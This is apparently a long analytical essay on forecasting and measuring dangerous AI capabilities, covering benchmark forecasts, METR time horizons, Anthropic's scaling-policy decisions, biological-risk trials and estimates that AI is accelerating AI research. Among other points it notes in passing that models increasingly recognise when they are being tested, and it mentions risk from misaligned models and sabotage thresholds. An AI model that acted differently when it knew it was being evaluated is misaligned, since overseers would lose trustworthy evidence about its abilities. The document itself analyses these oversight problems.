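This arithmetic helps to explain a dispute that Pimpale and colleagues summarise. In 2022 Srivastava and colleagues noticed that models' scores on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, jumped suddenly, and Wei and colleagues described these "emergent abilities" in more detail. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jumps depended heavily on how researchers graded the answers. A score that leaps when only fully correct answers get credit may rise steadily when partly correct answers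 count too.

The two findings are compatible, and the dispute is now mostly of historical interest. A jump can result from how a task is graded and still matter, because a person following a laboratory protocol needs every step to work. Schaeffer's result means that a tester might predict the jump by measuring the right steps beforehand. This is difficult in practice because real tasks do not come with a list of steps, and models can correct some of their own mistakes. In a 2024 study cited by Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict models' aggregate performance on BIG-Bench from computing power, but not their performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for capability thresholds, which usually concern a single ability rather than an average.

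### Forecasting test scores

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast a model's test scores. They started from either the computing power used to train the model or its release date. From there, they either predicted the score directly or predicted a general measure of ability and used that to estimate the score. The general measure was either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, or a statistical summary of its results on several tests.

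The methods were compared by predicting later results from earlier ones, using 38 models and six tests. The best method used a model's release date to predict the statistical summary, then used the summary to predict the score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Using the Chatbot Arena ratings instead raised the error to 9.5 points, and predicting directly from computing power raised it to about 12. The date probably did better than computing power because it also reflects improvements in algorithms.

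They then forecast the results of three tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. They based the forecasts on models' release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings because most leading companies no longer disclose how much computing power they use for training.

| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Strong performance expected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% with simple tools, 87% with the best | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
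| Cybench (hacking) | 55% with simple tools, 66% with the best | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73, where 1 equals an expert | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for the first two tests assume the best tools, which make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. A forecast for a dangerous ability would also have to assume how much effort an attacker puts into getting the most out of a model.

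Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That was about six points below the higher forecast, a good result for a prediction made almost a year earlier. The AI Futures Project's forecast in its scenario *AI 2027* was less accurate over a shorter period. The project predicted a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best score that month was about 75%, as a commenter pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The best score had been about 64% when the scenario appeared in April, so the project predicted roughly twice the gain that occurred.

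SWE-bench was a favourable case for forecasting, because models already solved many of the problems and their scores were rising steadily. Forecasters have almost nothing to extrapolate from when every model fails a test. This is often true of tests for dangerous capabilities, since companies choose thresholds that their current models have not reached.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Models also outgrow individual tests within a few years or even months, which makes it hard to follow a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into one scale. The work came from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Their equation is

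score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise on that test. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into the length of tasks that models could complete, which came to 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval reflects only uncertainty about the trend, and they warned that the trend could change if companies ran short of computing power or AI began to speed up research.

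Looking back over all the data, Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement had changed before, nearly doubling around April 2024. They also checked how the same method would have performed in September 2024, just before companies introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, and found that it would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test whether their method could detect such a change as it happened. It usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method always detects acceleration, an alarm would be correct only about 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. A developer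 that waits three months for a reliable answer would also need a wider safety margin.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in software and AI research, some lasting seconds and others hours. They then gave the same tasks to models. Each model attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

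P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

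The Rosetta Stone trend predicted progress well over this period. Ho and colleagues calculated that 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons growing about 7.6 times a year. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, that rate gives a horizon of about 29 hours in November 2026, while METR's older seven-month doubling gives only about 10. The close match is partly luck because the new tasks differ from the old ones, but anyone who planned around the older rate would have prepared much too late.

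The forecast time until models reach a given horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. Going from 27 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6 doublings. That would take about 18 months at the older rate, until May 2028, or about 9.5 months at the newer one, until early September 2027. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) extrapolated at the older rate in April and also arrived at month-long tasks in 2028.

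Nobody knows which rate will hold. The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argued in early 2026 that the faster pace would probably end in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error used so much of companies' computing budgets that they could no longer expand it as quickly. A tenfold increase a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. AI's growing contribution to research could even shorten the doubling time.

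### How reliable are the horizons?

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the predicted date for month-long tasks by more than four months at the newer doubling rate and more than eight at the older one.

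METR has found similar problems. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human completion times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to 60%. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. This barely changed the doubling time since 2019, but the collection still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

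Equal multiples of task length also do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress while models were in the easier range, but it cannot explain the fast growth since March 2025, because the best models were already past that range by then.

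Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, which always represent the same difference in temperature. A small gain on a test could be a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. This makes claims that AI is "improving exponentially" hard to interpret. The lack of fixed units is a serious problem for predicting what a model will be able to do at a particular score, but less of one for predicting when it will reach that score, provided that past scores follow a regular trend.

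### From test scores to real work

A model with a time horizon of 27 hours may still be too unreliable for some tasks that take people a day. METR (2026) warned in January that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. A curve fitted to those two figures gives a horizon of about one minute at 98% success and about 85 hours at 5%. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond what METR measured, but they show how much the horizon depends on the reliability a task requires.

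The success rate an attacker needs depends on the threat. A hacker's AI agent can try thousands of times, so a 5% success rate may be enough. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 92%. Someone making a biological weapon loses weeks of work with each failed attempt, runs a greater risk of being caught, and may not know which step went wrong. Models could therefore become dangerous for hacking long before they become dangerous for biology, even if their time horizons were the same in both.

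Tests also favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from test scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours.

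The gap could have other causes. Naam discusses the objections that some of the tasks may have been impossible, that the capabilities index may not be the best measure, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. Staff may also give AI the problems they are stuck on. But the figures are closer than any test results to what a company would want to know about automated research. If real ability always trailed the tests by a factor of 33, it would reach a given level about five doublings after the tests did, or 18 months later at the newer rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

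According to a critic in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR hoped to extrapolate time horizons to the abilities people most want warning of, including catastrophic harm and substantial automation of AI research. METR suggested that such automation might require a horizon of tens of hours. Public models have now reached that range, and AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. The prediction was therefore useful, but "substantial" automation could mean anything from a faster research team to no human researchers at all. Nobody has established what horizon would be enough for catastrophic harm.

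### Experts' forecasts and what happened

For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) about AI and biological risk. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts.

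The experts' forecasts were too late by about five years or more, for a result that was only months away. The test was new, and they may not have known how difficult it was for people. Individual virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored about 44%. Expertise in viruses did not help much in predicting AI, and a company that had timed its biological safeguards by these forecasts would have started far too late.

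General forecasting skill did not help much either. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

People who follow AI closely have also overestimated its progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that the best model might have a time horizon of eight hours by August, more than three times GPT-5's. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. METR's estimate for the best model passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than the arguments implied,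 which is a much smaller error than the virology experts made.

The AI Futures Project has since been surprised in the other direction. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reported that everyone in the group who made a forecast now expected the milestone in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

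The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. If METR was right, that speed-up had come five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, which had overestimated 2025 progress on SWE-bench. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace plausible, so the forecast could easily change again. Some of the field's most attentive forecasters had shifted their expectations by a year or more within three months, and most safeguards take longer than three months to build.

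### What can be scheduled

Companies can predict how much computing power they will train with because they decide it, but predicting this for the whole industry is harder. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. A regulator can use this range to plan its staffing, but cannot tell from it how many of the models will be dangerous.

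Test scores can be predicted to within a rough window of time. Suppose a company had decided in early 2025 that it needed a safeguard in place by the time models scored 90% on Cybench, and that building it would take nine months. Pimpale and colleagues' central forecast for that score was December 2026, so a company planning around it would have started in March 2026. To be ready by the early end of their 95% interval, it would have had to start in July 2025, and the safeguard might then have sat unused for three years. Still, planning around the central forecast makes little sense when being late could mean a catastrophe.

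Real harm is much harder to predict than benchmark results, partly because forecasters get so little feedback. They can learn from a mistaken SWE-bench prediction within months, but they could be wrong about catastrophic harm for decades without finding out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities. Even with this fivefold difference, a decade without such an epidemic would do little to show which estimate was right, because its probability would be 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one.

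## Can anyone tell when a threshold has been crossed?

A company that cannot forecast when its models will become dangerous can still test each new one. If the tests gave clear answers, a bad forecast would mostly leave the company less time to prepare. But since May 2025, Anthropic has been unable to show whether a model's biological weapons risk is low or high. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed.

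### The decision of May 2025

After testing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It warned that its next models might need them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on the most important tests, so Anthropic could not rule out the need, according to its report on the decision. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, did not claim to know that the model was risky, but said it was close enough that "we can't rule it out".

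Anthropic's policy at the time required the stricter safeguards even without proof of danger. They applied to any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. The company could remove them from Opus 4 later if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

The safeguards were also a fairly small burden. If Opus 4 didn't need them, Anthropic had wasted some money and inconvenienced some biologists. The company added classifiers, which are separate AI filters that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous help. They target long chains of advice on making a weapon, and let through single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. They need a moderate amount of extra computing power and occasionally block a legitimate question. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security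 controls to protect the model's weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It later described the burden on its operations as reasonable.

### Why the laboratory evidence came too late

By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high, because someone with all the right answers may still fail to carry out the experiment correctly.

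Anthropic therefore supported a long laboratory study, which Karnofsky called a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose which participants may use a model, then compare how many in each group complete the work. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the results remained ambiguous. The same day, Karnofsky called them forthcoming and said that, more than nine months after applying the safeguards, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

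Trials like this can easily be inconclusive, because few novices succeed at difficult laboratory work with or without help. Suppose 5% can finish a task using only the internet, and 10% can with a model. The model would double the number of capable people, which could matter a great deal. But researchers would need about 870 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 200 participants, the chance would be roughly 25%.

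The studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, as Anthropic noted. Researchers have to recruit participants, prepare a safe laboratory, wait for cells to grow and analyse the results, and more computing power speeds up very little of this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, three new generations of models would come out during a nine-month trial.

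By the time a slow trial ends, the model it tested is no longer the latest. If the trial shows that the old model helps novices make weapons, a newer and more capable one probably does too, unless its safeguards are better. But finding that the old model is harmless is little evidence that the new one is safe. A company could wait for the results before releasing a model, but that would mean pausing for nine months before knowing whether a pause was needed.

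The next biological threshold will be even harder to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Researchers cannot recruit hundreds of well-funded weapons teams for a test, as they can with novices. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new ones.

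Other developers have also taken precautions without establishing whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic says some use classifiers similar to its own against biological misuse. OpenAI shut down its research system after the Hugging Face break-in without confirming whether it had reached the "critical" tier. These developers could act without an answer because neither precaution required them to stop building new models.

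### What a positive test is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is over the line. Its test flags 90% of dangerous models, but also 50% of safe ones, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to an attacker. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe. The test would flag 18 of the dangerous ones and 40 of the safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

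18 / (18 + 40) = 31%

The test would clear the other 2 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so a model it clears has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. That is quite reassuring, whereas a flag raises the probability of danger only from 20% to 31%. But as models learn more biology, even safe ones stop being cleared. If the test eventually flagged 90% of safe models too, a flag would leave the probability at 20%. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a clear result less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

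A test result that implies a 31% chance of danger can still justify some precautions, depending on their cost and the harm they would prevent. If extra filters cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, they are worth buying whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, so 31% is enough. If a pause costs $20 billion and would prevent $40 billion of harm, the company needs to be at least 50% sure that the model is dangerous, so 31% is too low.

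Rivals may not find the result convincing at all, because how worried they are afterwards depends on how worried they were before.

| Chance of danger before the test | After a flag | After a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |

A rival whose initial estimate was 2% would not even buy the filters. It could accept every detail of the test and still reasonably carry on. To raise the rival's estimate above 50%, the first company would need positive results from seven independent tests with the same error rates. Real tests of biological knowledge are not independent, because a safe model that knows enough to trigger one will probably trigger the others.

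Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the test flagged only 5% of safe models, a flag would raise the first company's estimate from 20% to 82%, and the sceptical rival's from 2% to 27%. Laboratory trials are an attempt to get evidence this reliable. For now, Anthropic has acknowledged that it has a weak case for asking other companies to act because it is uncertain itself.

### A moving definition of automated research

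AI's ability to do AI research should be easier to measure, since developers can watch it happen in their own offices, but Anthropic has repeatedly changed what it is looking for.

| Policy | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Fully automate entry-level AI research; at a second, higher level, dramatically speed up progress |
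| July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress |

Under the July 2026 policy, "double" means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each ordinarily improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled if a company achieves that in one year. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and AI must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the increase.

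This definition addresses what people fear most, a process that feeds on itself, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The company also decided in July that the threshold would not be met if AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose good ideas became so hard to find that progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI kept it steady. AI would be doubling the speed of research, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because the overall trend would look normal. It reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

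A measure of speed also shows a change only after it has gone on for some time. The entry-level test could in principle give a result for a new model within weeks, but someone would have to decide what counts as replacing a junior researcher.

### What Anthropic's risk reports found

In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

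METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it released the model.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The company acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but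 added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance for safety, but it can determine whether a company has to say that its model crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

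METR published that review on 5 November. In the same week, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing papers that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). It has since said that it meets the threshold. If METR's suspicion about the July models was correct, Anthropic took about four months to acknowledge the crossing publicly. At METR's latest estimate of the rate of progress, the length of tasks that models can complete more than doubles in that time.

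### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR had much better access than outsiders usually get. Its staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from the company.

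Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Based on the company's example of ordinary progress, 1.5 times the earlier rate would mean a 27-fold gain in a year, and 2.8 times would mean about a 470-fold gain.

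The choice of method adds more uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggested two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors'. Only the first explanation would put the company further below the threshold.

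People outside the company could see even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that anyone looking only at public models could have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. He thought METR's data on unreleased models made that argument untenable. He also noted that within about six weeks the estimates rose from at least 1.5 in the documentation for one Claude model to about 1.7 for another, and then to METR's 1.9.

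A doubled pace crosses the threshold only if AI is a plausible cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right and Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

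Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also explained why surveys of researchers' productivity can be misleading. In Anthropic's example, algorithms provide half of ordinary progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for improving algorithms, researchers then have to become nine times as productive.

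Cotra estimated very roughly that researchers would have to become ten times as productive to double the pace of progress, partly because new ideas become harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that they were getting about twelve times as much done. But on the same assumptions, a company whose researchers were twice as productive would be progressing only about 20% faster. A threshold of "twice as productive" is therefore much lower than a threshold of "twice as fast", although they sound alike.

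Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, but it makes a shared response harder to arrange, because the details most likely to convince a rival that AI is speeding up research may also help the rival speed up its own. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing everything would therefore make Anthropic's claims easier to check but might not settle the matter.

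### Harder to measure as it improves

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. One reason is that finding tasks models cannot already do takes a lot of expert time. If METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and had two people attempt each one, it would need 3,200 hours of expert work. That is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and models would soon master many of the tasks.

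With too few long tasks, the results become very imprecise. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but as Cotra noted, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, models take about 13 months to go from the bottom of that range to the top. If a company had set its threshold at 24 hours, METR's test could not have shown whether the model was several months short of the threshold or several months past it.

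The other reason is that important parts of research have no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI cannot yet meet Anthropic's threshold by replacing all of the company's researchers. It could still meet the threshold the other way, by greatly speeding up research while people choose what to study. Testing AI on work that a computer can't check is also slow, because people have to grade it by hand, and they can disagree about the results.

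A company could make its AI look close to replacing researchers, or far from it, by choosing which tasks to count, as OpenAI's figures show. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, double the 23% they completed in March, according to OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only about 25% of the time when writing code for running models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one did not affect the other, agents would complete both only about 20% of the time.

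Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post in the same series, had announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible, because an intern gets help and "can carry out" does not mean "usually completes". OpenAI had set the intern as a goal, so it had a reason to report success. A company that had to stop once it built such an intern could use the same 46% to argue that it had not built one.

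### Who has to prove what?

When tests cannot show whether a model has crossed the threshold, the outcome depends on what the rule requires in that case. It could require a company to act unless it can show that its model is safe, or only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous.

The two rules lead to different results in the earlier example with 100 models if the first requires safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 5% and the second only when it is above 50%. Under the first rule, the company protects all 58 flagged models, including 40 that aren't dangerous, but leaves 2 dangerous models unprotected because the test cleared them. Under the second rule, it protects none, because even a flagged model has only a 31% chance of being dangerous. All 20 dangerous models then go without protection, even though the company tested every one of them and followed its rule.

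The first rule is better if preventing the harm from 18 dangerous models is worth more than the cost of 58 sets of safeguards, which means a dangerous model would have to do harm worth more than about 3.2 times the cost of one set. Filters easily meet this condition. A $20 billion pause would meet it only if the model would do more than about $64 billion of harm, or $258 billion if rivals would cause three-quarters of that harm anyway. Demanding proof of safety therefore makes most sense for cheap precautions, or for expensive ones that everyone takes together.

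Karnofsky thought in 2026 that he had overestimated how willing policymakers were to treat AI as "dangerous until proven safe". He also expected the grey zone to last a long time. A rule that stops development throughout the grey zone could therefore halt it for many years, which people who want to stop AI now would welcome but most companies and governments would not. If a rule instead allows development throughout the grey zone, a model could stay there until it caused the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

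It also matters who judges the evidence, because a company that has to prove safety only to itself may accept weak evidence, such as a small survey. In February, Anthropic accepted its own argument that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR found that the evidence did not support it.

Anthropic's current policy treats doubt differently for different dangers. The threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a model could do serious and irreversible damage, but Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met only "if we determine" that it is. The rule it used for Opus 4 in 2025 would have required a company to apply the stricter safeguards if it privately thought it plausible that it had exceeded a factor of 2, whereas the same doubt did not count as a crossing under the rule in force in August 2026. Anthropic had a practical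 reason to be less strict about automated research, since the measures it recommends at that threshold include protecting models from the most capable states, which would cost far more than filters for biology questions.

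## Have AI companies kept their promises about future safeguards?

Promises to stop have mostly gone untested, because no company has said that its models met the conditions for a halt. Anthropic, for example, never had to pause under the policy it replaced in February 2026. Promises to publish a document by a certain date or to build a certain filter are easier to judge, and companies have kept many of these, though often late. Companies have also rewritten some of their more demanding promises before they were due, and people disagree about whether that counts as breaking them.

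### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for its next level. The company also promised to define the tests for each level before it trained models at the level below, so ASL-4 tests had to exist before it trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then consult governments before loosening its restrictions and make its case publicly as far as it could.

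A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had changed its tests of AI autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The tests in one field could not show whether a model was below the dangerous level by the sixfold buffer the policy required.

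Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three days clearly didn't matter, but the buffer was supposed to give the company time to prepare. Outsiders would probably never have heard of most of these lapses if Anthropic had not published them. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the rule. Version 2.0, of October 2024, allowed six months of improvements to a model between full rounds of tests, up from three. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates, because Anthropic no longer thought the science was good enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

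Version 2.0 was stricter in another respect. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold, whereas before it could rely on tests chosen in advance. Because of this rule, it later added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. But a footnote widened the escape clause, which 13 months earlier had covered a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

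Anthropic made two more changes shortly before it first had to apply its higher safeguards. On 31 March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". On 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard.

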